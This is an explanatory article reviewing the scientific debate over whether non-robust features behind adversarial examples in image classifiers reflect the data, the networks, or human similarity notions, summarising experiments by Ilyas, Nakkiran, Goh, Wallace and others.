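# Are non-robust features properties of the data or artefacts of human notions of similarity?

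## What is a non-robust feature, and what is in dispute?

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "panda" or "school bus". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. In 2013 researchers at Google and elsewhere reported that they could make such a network change its label for a picture by altering the picture so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an *adversarial example*, and they still disagree about why such examples exist.

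One influential explanation, from 2019, is that the networks rely on *non-robust features*. These are patterns that help predict the right label in ordinary pictures, but that a tiny alteration can erase or reverse. People mostly do not notice them. This leaves open whether the patterns belong to the data, to the network that learns them, or to the human standard for treating two pictures as the same.

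### How an adversarial example works

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a neural network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, labelled correctly. When they added a faint pattern to the photograph, GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. People cannot detect the change, as the philosopher Cameron Buckner notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020).

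For a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A *classifier* is a function that turns such a list, x, into a label. The *label* y that comes with each picture in the collection counts as correct. Researchers assume that the pairs of pictures and labels come from a *data distribution*, D, which makes some pairs more probable than others. The training pictures and the fresh pictures used for testing are both samples from D. Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters, θ) to lower a *loss*, a score for how wrong its outputs are. High accuracy on the test pictures is then evidence that the network has learned something about D and has not merely memorised its training pictures.

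A *norm* assigns a size to a change δ, which lets us define what counts as a "small" alteration. The max norm, or ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the list. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker must keep the size of δ below a limit, ε, and the *perturbation set* contains every change within that limit. For the panda, ε was 0.007 in the max norm, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Limits are often a little larger. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 4/255 as a common choice, and Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used 8/255 for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

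Random noise of this size does very little to a network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that introduced adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them. The network still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

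The attacker's advantage is knowing which way to push. The *gradient* of the loss with respect to the picture lists, for every number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This method takes one step. Most later work uses a stronger method, *projected gradient descent*, which takes many smaller steps and pulls the picture back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, say "ostrich", lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

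A change computed to mislead one network often misleads others, even those with a different design or training set, which is called *transfer*. Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on the handwritten digits. The changes they computed for one of them, a simple linear classifier, misled each of the other five on 34% to 76% of the digits, while random noise about twice as strong misled those five on at most 16%. For some other pairs of classifiers, the transfer rate was as low as 2%. An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for transfer, because networks trained separately would not be expected to share a purely accidental weakness.

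The best-known defence is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the data distribution, and S for the perturbation set. The inner part is the attack, a search for the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures. *Standard training* leaves out the inner part and lowers the loss on unaltered pictures.

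### The first explanations

Early on, researchers suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, so that their outputs could change abruptly between training pictures, and that they had *overfitted*, or learned accidental patterns in the training set. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. But they also found that adversarial examples carry over between networks trained on entirely different pictures, which is hard to explain by overfitting because such networks should have learned different accidental patterns.

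Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are too linear. In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the picture's n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, changing every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by ε·m·n. The max norm of the change is ε however large n is, so in a big picture many invisible changes together shift the score a lot.

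Others attributed adversarial examples to high dimension itself. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved that on a sphere with very many dimensions, nearly every point in a large enough class lies close to the edge of that class. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved that in a similar setting, for any model with even a small test error rate, a typical point lies close to one the model misclassifies.

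All of these ideas have some support, but none explains all the evidence. Less linear classifiers have not proved more robust, for example, and adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on datasets whose high dimension might seem to rule them out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made both points in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They also objected that the older accounts all treated adversarial examples as aberrations.

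### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a problem with two labels, such as cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A *feature* is any function f that assigns a number to a picture. How furry the picture looks is a feature, and so is a weighted sum of all its pixels, even if nobody has a name for that sum. To keep features comparable, they shift and scale each one to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data distribution.

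A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. So the condition means that, on average over the data distribution, the feature points towards the correct label, with a strength of at least ρ. (A feature that reliably points the wrong way becomes useful with a minus sign in front.)

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

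E[ inf over δ ∈ Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the perturbation set for the picture x, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that changes in the set can produce or approach. The feature must still point towards the correct label, on average, after the worst allowed change to every picture.

A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. Under this definition, the attack has to make the feature's correlation with the label negative. Usage has since become looser. For example, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes non-robust features as faint, fine-grained directions that predict the label on clean inputs and that an attack easily disrupts.

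Andrew Ilyas gave an everyday illustration of the distinction between robust and non-robust features in Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*. A floppy ear is robust because it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern can also indicate the class, but it is non-robust because small changes can hide it or replace it with the faint pattern of another class.

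A made-up example shows how the formulas work. Suppose that pictures have 10,000 grey pixels, and that cats and dogs are equally common. Each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, around a mean brightness of 0.52 in cat pictures and 0.48 in dog pictures. A single pixel is almost no guide to the label, with a correlation of about 0.1. The average brightness of a whole picture typically differs from 0.52 for cats or 0.48 for dogs by only about 0.002, and its correlation with the label is 0.995, which makes it about as useful as a feature can be.

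An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can darken a cat picture so that its average brightness falls from 0.52 to 0.489, which is more typical of dog pictures. Brightening a dog picture does the reverse. Under this attack, the quantity in the second formula is −0.57, so average brightness is a useful, non-robust feature.

Because the infimum is inside the average, the attacker can pick a different change for each picture, darkening the cats and brightening the dogs. If the infimum were outside, the attacker would have to use one change for all pictures. Brightening every picture by 0.031, for example, would shift the cats and dogs equally and leave the correlation unchanged.

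A classifier, in this framework, adds up its features with weights and outputs the sign of the total:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

In a real network, the features are the values in the last layer before the output. Standard training gives weight to any feature that lowers the loss on unaltered pictures, whether or not the feature is robust. Adversarial training takes robustness into account, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that a network with standard training had 95.25% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack with a limit of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, a change of that size alters each number by about 0.009. Their adversarially trained network had 90.83% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 70.90% under the same attack.

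The definitions have known weaknesses. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a set of invited comments on the paper, includes one by Gabriel Goh on "contaminated" features. A contaminated feature is the sum of a robust, useful feature, such as the shape of the ears, and an irrelevant pattern that an attacker can change by a large amount. The sum still correlates with the label and an attacker can still reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust even though its predictive part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such features, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation for what networks learn.

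Nakkiran objects more broadly that the definition is "vacuous", because every data distribution has non-robust features in this sense. For any robust feature f, there is a non-robust function that agrees with f on the data. One might build it by giving the function the wrong sign at points right beside the data. If Nakkiran is right, we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has non-robust features. It would be informative to find that networks learn particular non-robust features from the data.

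### Two claims in one definition

"Useful but non-robust" combines two claims. A feature's usefulness depends only on the feature, the pictures and their labels, so if average brightness correlates with "cat" in D, that is a fact about D. Its robustness also depends on the perturbation set Δ, which people choose.

In the brightness example, lowering the limit from 8/255 to 4/255 raises the worst-case figure from −0.57 to 0.21, which makes average brightness a robust feature. The pictures, labels and function are the same as before, and researchers use both limits.

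Researchers usually justify their choice of the set Δ by appealing to human vision. Mądry and colleagues wrote that for images they choose the set "so that it captures perceptual similarity between images", and they named better notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but their formulas account for human perception only through Δ, and only as well as a norm and a number can approximate it.

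A third factor is which functions the network computes. A dataset admits an enormous number of useful functions, and a given network computes only some of them, which may depend on its design, size and training. Some of the disagreement comes from answering different questions, because asking whether non-robust features are "in the data" could mean asking about the correlation with the label, the choice of Δ, or why networks learn these functions and not others.

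### The positions

The dispute is still open. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), the prevailing view is now that non-robust features are "spurious shortcuts", which differs from the original idea that they are perfectly good evidence.

The original idea is that non-robust features are properties of the data. Ilyas and colleagues hold that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the labels of new images but that small perturbations can flip. Their main evidence comes from networks that learned from such patterns alone. They argue that networks learn these patterns because standard training rewards any signal that predicts the label.

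The same authors also hold that non-robustness reflects a mismatch with people. In their conclusion, they call these features non-robust "under a human-selected notion of similarity" and describe adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon. These views are compatible because the first concerns usefulness and the second concerns Δ. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say they did not claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that they result purely from the dataset.

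Several other researchers place the cause of adversarial examples in the network, but they disagree about what it is. Nakkiran holds that some adversarial examples are aberrations of a particular classifier and do not correspond to anything in the data distribution, though he accepts that the standard attacks do find predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts this distinction and calls examples that do not use non-robust features *adversarial bugs*.

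Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features are useful for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. But they regard these features as shortcuts peculiar to supervised learning, because the features are much less useful to networks trained by other methods.

A third group points to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that this interference is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and they present it as a complement to explanations based on the data. Gorton and Lewis think this interference may be the primary cause.

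Buckner suggests that some of these features may be *processing artefacts*, systematic patterns produced when an instrument interacts with the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. Such a pattern can be useful for prediction even though it is neither a plain property of the thing observed nor random noise. Buckner therefore wants a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce before anyone decides which of their features are real.

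## Do the patterns that attacks exploit predict labels in unaltered data?

An attack on a classifier changes a picture in whatever way moves the network's output most. The change might exploit a quirk of that network unrelated to how, say, cats and dogs differ, or it might add a pattern that really helps to tell them apart. The network gives the wrong answer in both cases, so a successful attack does not show which has happened.

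Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment to separate the two. They built a training set in which the attacks' changes were almost the only guide to the right labels, trained a new network on it, and tested the network on ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues explain that a network that learned from changes exploiting a quirk would come to depend on the quirk, and would do badly on ordinary pictures because the quirk doesn't help there.

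### Learning from mislabelled pictures

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on correctly labelled pictures. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common design.
2. For each training picture, pick a target class and run projected gradient descent to find a small change that makes the network give the target as its answer. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the attack took 100 steps.
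3. Store the altered picture with the target as its label. A dog that the network now labels "cat" enters the new training set as a cat.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone, again in the standard way, and measure its accuracy on the original test pictures, which are unaltered and correctly labelled.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

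Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With *random targets*, every class was equally likely for every picture. With *fixed targets*, each picture received the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labelled "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks' accuracy on the original test pictures was as follows:

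| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet ones because the baseline is clearer. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58% if each class supplies equally many test pictures.

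The CIFAR-10 result has held up. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected separately, and found 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the usual test set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports a replication on CIFAR-10 with 62.0% accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. The second figure is ten points below the original but more than three times the accuracy of guessing.

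### Why fixed targets make the stronger test

With random targets, what a picture visibly shows has almost no connection with its label. Dogs appear under all ten labels about equally often, so learning the shape of a dog does not help a network predict the label.

With fixed targets, visible shapes are actively misleading. Every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, so a network can fit the training set very well by learning that dog shapes mean "frog", but it will then label the real dogs in the test set as frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The attack could not reverse the robust features, so they still indicate the original label instead of the new one. Only the non-robust features both match the new label, because the attack changed them, and predict correct labels in the original data.

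The new network must therefore have relied heavily on the faint patterns to score 43.7%, even though an easy visible rule was available. Ilyas and colleagues measured this preference by shifting the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so that "frog" became the right answer for a dog. The network scored only 16.2% on these shifted labels, which means it followed the faint patterns much more often than the visible shapes.

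As a control, they also computed the changes against an adversarially trained network. Changes of this size rarely alter such a network's prediction, so they should add few non-robust features. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, as one would expect of a network that learns from visible shapes. So relabelling alone does not produce the effect, and the changes have to come from an attack on a network with standard training.

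Fixed targets also address Gabriel Goh's "contaminated" features. An attack on such a feature would reverse only its irrelevant part. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the predictive part would then be paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from it would fail on the test pictures.

### Learning and transfer

If different networks pick up the same non-robust features from the data, that would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. Attacks on ResNet-50 should then work better against network designs that are better at picking up the features ResNet-50 uses.

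Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-target set made with ResNet-50 and recording each one's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They also trained each design on the original data and recorded how often attacks made for ResNet-50 misled it. The designs that learned most from the fixed-target set were also the ones the attacks misled most often. The same held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the wrong label the attacker wanted.

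Five designs are a small sample, but Nakkiran added a useful sixth case by building adversarial examples that do not transfer. Nakkiran found that a network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures from these examples. When Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their plot, it fell on the same trend line. Two networks might share a quirk for many reasons, such as a similar design, but a shared quirk would not help either one classify new pictures.

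### Could robust features have leaked in?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a different explanation for the new networks' accuracy. The attacks might add faint traces of robust features to the pictures, and the networks might learn from those.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that this can happen with random targets, and give a simple example. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because no attack can change its sign. When the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. But attacks towards "cat" raise it slightly and attacks towards "dog" lower it, so after the attacks it is weakly correlated with the new labels. A network could learn the right rule from this correlation.

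Goh measured the leak with ten features, one for each class, from a linear classifier trained to be robust. Because the features are linear, one can calculate exactly how far an attack can move them. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on only these ten features of the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. With random targets, its accuracy was 23.5%.

The right comparison for this figure is the 63.3% that a full network reached on CIFAR-10. (Goh uses 88%, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet.) Guessing scores 10%, so leakage into these ten features could account for about a quarter of the full network's accuracy above chance. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because more complicated robust features might also have leaked.

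With fixed targets, the same classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh found no evidence of leakage in this case and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy. The control with the adversarially trained network supports this. Attacks on that network should be the most likely to add robust features, yet with fixed targets, a new network trained on the attacked images learned almost nothing about the correct labels. The random-target result therefore overstates how much networks can learn from non-robust features alone, and 43.7% is the safer figure for CIFAR-10.

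### Is one network merely copied into another?

Another objection is that the new network may only be recovering what the first one learned. The first network learned from correctly labelled pictures, then determined both the changes and, in effect, the new labels. Researchers use the term *distillation* for training one network to imitate another from its outputs.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that such copying can happen without any attack. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, and used it to label all 50,000 training pictures. He then discarded every picture it had labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

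In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. The labels were nonsense, with a dress labelled "8", for instance. But a new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels correctly recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

Wallace concluded that learning from adversarial examples is a special case of learning from another network's errors, and that such learning does not require the small changes. The experiments show this, and also that a network can learn about digits from a training set that contains none, as long as the labels carry enough information about how another network recognises digits.

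Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network cannot be copying the first one's parameters, since the experiment also works when the two have different designs. The new network must therefore be learning features from the first, as they had claimed. They suggested that Wallace's briefly trained network might have linked green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labelled a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this mistake would learn to link green with "frog", which often predicts the correct label.

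They also argued that a new network won't necessarily copy the first one just because its training labels match the first network's answers. All of Nakkiran's non-transferable examples carry the labels the first network gives them, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them.

A small demonstration by Wallace helps show how much the objection can explain. He trained a network on 32 randomly placed points in a square, with random labels, until it had memorised them all. A second network, trained only on adversarial examples for the first, labelled 23 of the 32 points correctly. Information about the memorised labels had passed from the first network to the second, even though the labels followed no pattern. But the test used the same points that the first network had memorised. On new points with random labels, neither network could have done better than chance.

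The CIFAR-10 test pictures, in contrast, were new to both networks. A copy of the first network can do well on them only if what it copied is useful for new pictures. Distillation therefore describes how the information reached the new network, and is compatible with the features being useful. But it weakens a stronger reading of the experiment, that the altered pictures contain bits of "frog" in the way ordinary pictures of frogs do.

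### A mathematical account

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki wrote two papers on what an adversarial change contains and why a network can learn from it. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) studies a network with a single hidden layer that sorts pictures into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The paper assumes that the training pictures are nearly *orthogonal*, which means that no two of them have much in common as lists of numbers.

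Earlier work had shown that such a network, after very long training, classifies a new picture z by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩

Here xₙ is a training picture, yₙ is its label, λₙ is a positive weight and z is the new picture. The inner product ⟨xₙ, z⟩ multiplies the corresponding pixel values of the two pictures and adds up the results, so it is large when they are alike. In effect, the network adds up the labels of all the training pictures, each weighted by λₙ and by how similar its picture is to the new one.

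The best attack on F with a limit of ε in the ℓ2 norm, aiming for the label tₙ, is the change

ηₙ = ε · tₙ · Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ / ‖Σ λₖ yₖ xₖ‖

The perturbation the attack adds is a faint composite of the whole training set. If the target is +1, the attack adds a little of every picture in that class and subtracts a little of every picture in the other. The perturbation therefore contains information about both classes, though it may look like noise.

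Now train a second network on the altered pictures with their new labels. Its decision depends on the sign of

Σ λ′ₙ tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · F(z) / ‖Σ λₙ yₙ xₙ‖

where λ′ₙ are the weights in the second network. The first term comes from the mislabelled pictures themselves, and the second comes from the changes. The second term always has the same sign as F(z), so whenever it is the larger of the two, the second network agrees with the first.

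With random targets, the votes of the mislabelled pictures have random signs and largely cancel out, but the changes all carry the same information, so their effects add up. For a test picture that is slightly similar to all N training pictures, each with d numbers, the votes contribute a term at most of order d/N, while the changes contribute one of order d/√N. With enough training pictures, the changes therefore have the larger effect. The main exceptions are test pictures that closely resemble a few training pictures and have little in common with the rest.

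The theory also covers a more extreme version of the experiment, which adds the attack's changes to random noise instead of natural pictures. A network trained only on these noise images can still classify natural pictures correctly.

The proof assumes nearly orthogonal data, which real photographs are not, and allows only small changes. The second analysis in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) allows any data distribution, changes of any size and the ordinary one-step gradient attack. However, it requires the hidden layer's width to grow with the square of d. For CIFAR-10 pictures, d² is over nine million, although about 100 hidden units were enough in the paper's experiments with artificial data.

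In this setting, too, the change is a weighted sum of the training pictures, plus a remainder that matters less as training goes on and d grows. A training picture gets more weight if it activates many of the same hidden units as the picture under attack. The researchers prove that the two networks agree on a test picture if two simplified formulas, one for each network, both give clear answers with the same sign. Requiring the same sign comes close to assuming the agreement that the theorem is meant to explain, so the theorem is more informative about where the networks agree than about how often they do.

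Together the two papers make the relabelling experiment much less mysterious. They also cite experiments in which networks trained on entirely mislabelled adversarial examples reached 77% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on handwritten digits. But they leave three gaps that matter for the dispute over non-robust features:

- The main results assume random targets. For swapped labels, the two-class counterpart of fixed targets, the first paper needs the additional assumption that networks with standard training concentrate on non-robust features.
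- The theorems show that the second network agrees with the first, and do not show that either is right. If the first network had only memorised random labels, the second could still copy it, as in Wallace's example with 32 points.
- The first paper explicitly sets aside whether the features in the changes are robust. A composite of all the training pictures might well include some robust features, which would fit with Goh's findings about leakage.

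### Evidence that needs no attack

One way to avoid the concerns about leakage and copying is to look for useful, inconspicuous patterns in unaltered images, such as in their finest details.

Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns of different *frequencies*. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as a sky that gets paler towards the horizon. High frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next, as in fur or grainy surfaces. In 2019 Dong Yin and colleagues used an extreme filter to remove everything except the high frequencies from ImageNet photographs. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people, but networks trained on such pictures chose the right label out of 1,000 for 50% of the filtered test pictures.

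No other network had altered or relabelled these photographs, so neither leakage nor distillation can explain the result. The patterns were already in the photographs, and they predicted the labels of new ones. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the finding as further evidence that networks will rely on useful features that look meaningless to people.

The result does not prove that attacks exploit these patterns, but a related test suggests a connection. When researchers add a single wave pattern to every test picture, networks with standard training classify the pictures well if the wave has a low frequency and poorly if it has a medium or high one. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to medium and high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to low ones. So at least some of the fine detail that helps networks classify pictures is in the same frequency range as small disturbances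 that cause errors.

The detail that remains in the grey, filtered pictures is "invisible" only because it is too faint for people to notice. They can see it quite easily when the contrast is increased.

### Taking the non-robust features out

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing those features should make networks more robust without any change to the training method. Ilyas and colleagues also tested this by building a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10.

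They began with an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. Let g(x) stand for the values in its last layer before the output when it processes the picture x. For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted it in 1,000 small steps to minimise

‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂

where xᵣ is the picture under adjustment. The finished picture has nearly the same robust features as x, and it gets the label of x. Its other features come from a randomly chosen picture, so they should have no connection with the label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves the other features alone, which nobody can check directly because there is no list of them.

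As a control, they repeated the procedure with a network trained in the standard way. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, both unaltered and under attacks with two ℓ2-norm limits.

| Training | Unaltered | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, on original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
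| Standard, on robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, on control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified pictures produced a network that withstood many attacks, while the same training on the original or control pictures did not. Engstrom and colleagues infer that no part of the standard training method is enough by itself to make networks vulnerable, since the method gave a fairly robust network when the data changed. At the larger limit on attack size, however, this network's accuracy under attack was less than a third of that of an adversarially trained network.

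Li and colleagues later examined whether even this partial robustness was real by rebuilding the dataset and testing networks with AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. They concluded that the robustness was largely illusory and that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust. Their results support the second conclusion better than the first. With a limit of 4/255 in the max norm, accuracy was 14.35% under projected gradient descent and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a difference of only about two percentage points. With the original limit of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.93%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported.

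Training details mattered more. Researchers often vary the training pictures at random by flipping them, cropping them or changing their colours. Li and colleagues found that accuracy under attack with the ℓ2 limit rose from 8.24% with none of these variations to 20.76% with all three. This may help explain why another group, which used no such variations, had found that the dataset gave no robustness. Li and colleagues also found very little robustness in networks that learned from the robustified pictures by methods other than supervised learning.

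In the replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, the robustness of the network trained on robustified pictures depended heavily on the size of the attack. Under attacks limited to 3/255 in the max norm, its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for standard training on the original pictures and 83.2% for adversarial training. With a limit of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while adversarial training still gave 61.6%. The larger limit is a much harsher test than the original one, since changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change of about 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm, more than three times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed.

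One possible reason for the gap is that adversarial training also protects a network against its own individual flaws, which a cleaner dataset would not do. The 2026 paper tested this by training four more networks on the robustified pictures in the same way. An attack that exploits a flaw in only one network should barely change the outputs of the others. But at 8/255, over 90% of the successful attacks clearly changed the other networks' outputs too, which suggests that they exploited shared features.

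The paper therefore attributes the gap to non-robust features that re-emerge during training. As a further check, its authors repeated the robustifying procedure but replaced the adversarially trained network with the one trained on the robustified pictures. If that network relied on robust features, the new pictures should have looked like the classes on their labels. Instead, they mostly looked like the random pictures the procedure started from, as the control pictures do. This evidence comes from inspecting examples by eye, but it agrees with the test on the four other networks.

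Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. An adversarially trained network may combine many fragile patterns into something stable, while a network with standard training can use the fragile patterns in the same pictures separately. They write that features "are defined by how the input is processed to solve the task". If so, it will often be impossible to build a dataset that forces a network with standard training to use only robust features.

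## Do some adversarial examples exploit no pattern in the data at all?

The relabelling experiment shows that the usual attacks add patterns that help to predict labels, but not whether an attack could succeed without such patterns. Nakkiran found that one could, by designing an attack that misleads the network it targets but hardly any other.

### An attack that misleads only one network

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label a picture of a dog "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so following the gradient towards "plane" tends to make the picture bluer, and blueness does help predict "plane". Nakkiran wanted to cancel such changes and keep any others that would mislead the network.

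Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, as the network to attack. Ten more networks of the same design learned from the same CIFAR-10 pictures but started from different random parameters. The attack lowers the sum of two losses:

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the network under attack, t is the target label, the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the correct label. The first term pushes f towards "plane", while the second pushes the other ten towards "dog". The sum therefore favours changes that affect only f. Extra blue helps the attacker little because it would move all eleven networks towards "plane".

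Nakkiran then tested the altered pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. The table shows the share of pictures that received the target label.

| Attack | Attacked network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit 8/255 in the max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Standard, limit 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% |

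The low figures for the new network are a little surprising, because the attack only had to spare the ten networks it knew about.

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. With the max-norm limit, a network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and one trained on the non-transferring examples classified 2.5% correctly. With the ℓ2 limit, the figures were 33.2% and 2.8%.

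Scores this far below chance suggest that the network relied on the visible shapes. On the shifted labels, where a dog counts as a "frog", the network trained on the max-norm examples scored 75.9%. But the second term of Nakkiran's loss adds evidence for the correct class to every picture, which makes a new network even more likely to rely on the dog patterns. The 2.5% score may therefore be partly due to this extra evidence.

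Random targets largely avoid the problem, because the original class then has almost no connection with the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested both versions with Nakkiran's attack. The new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for standard attacks. The random-target result is more informative, because the network did barely better than guessing even though no visible shape was misleading it.

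In the original experiment, the new network followed the faint patterns much more often than the visible shapes. In Nakkiran's max-norm version with the standard attack, it followed the visible shapes more often, scoring 40.4% on the shifted labels and 23.7% on the correct ones. Networks can learn from the faint patterns in both cases, but whether they rely more on those patterns or on the shapes seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

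### Fragile networks from robust data

Nakkiran's second example uses artificial data with no fragile patterns for a network to learn. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and starts as all white (every pixel 1) or all black (every pixel −1). Random noise then shifts each pixel by up to 0.1. The label gives the colour, but a random 10% of the labels are wrong.

The simple rule of checking whether the pixels are positive or negative works here. An attacker would have to change the pixels by more than 0.9 to defeat it.

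Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the noise already in the pictures, was then enough to flip its answer for almost every test picture.

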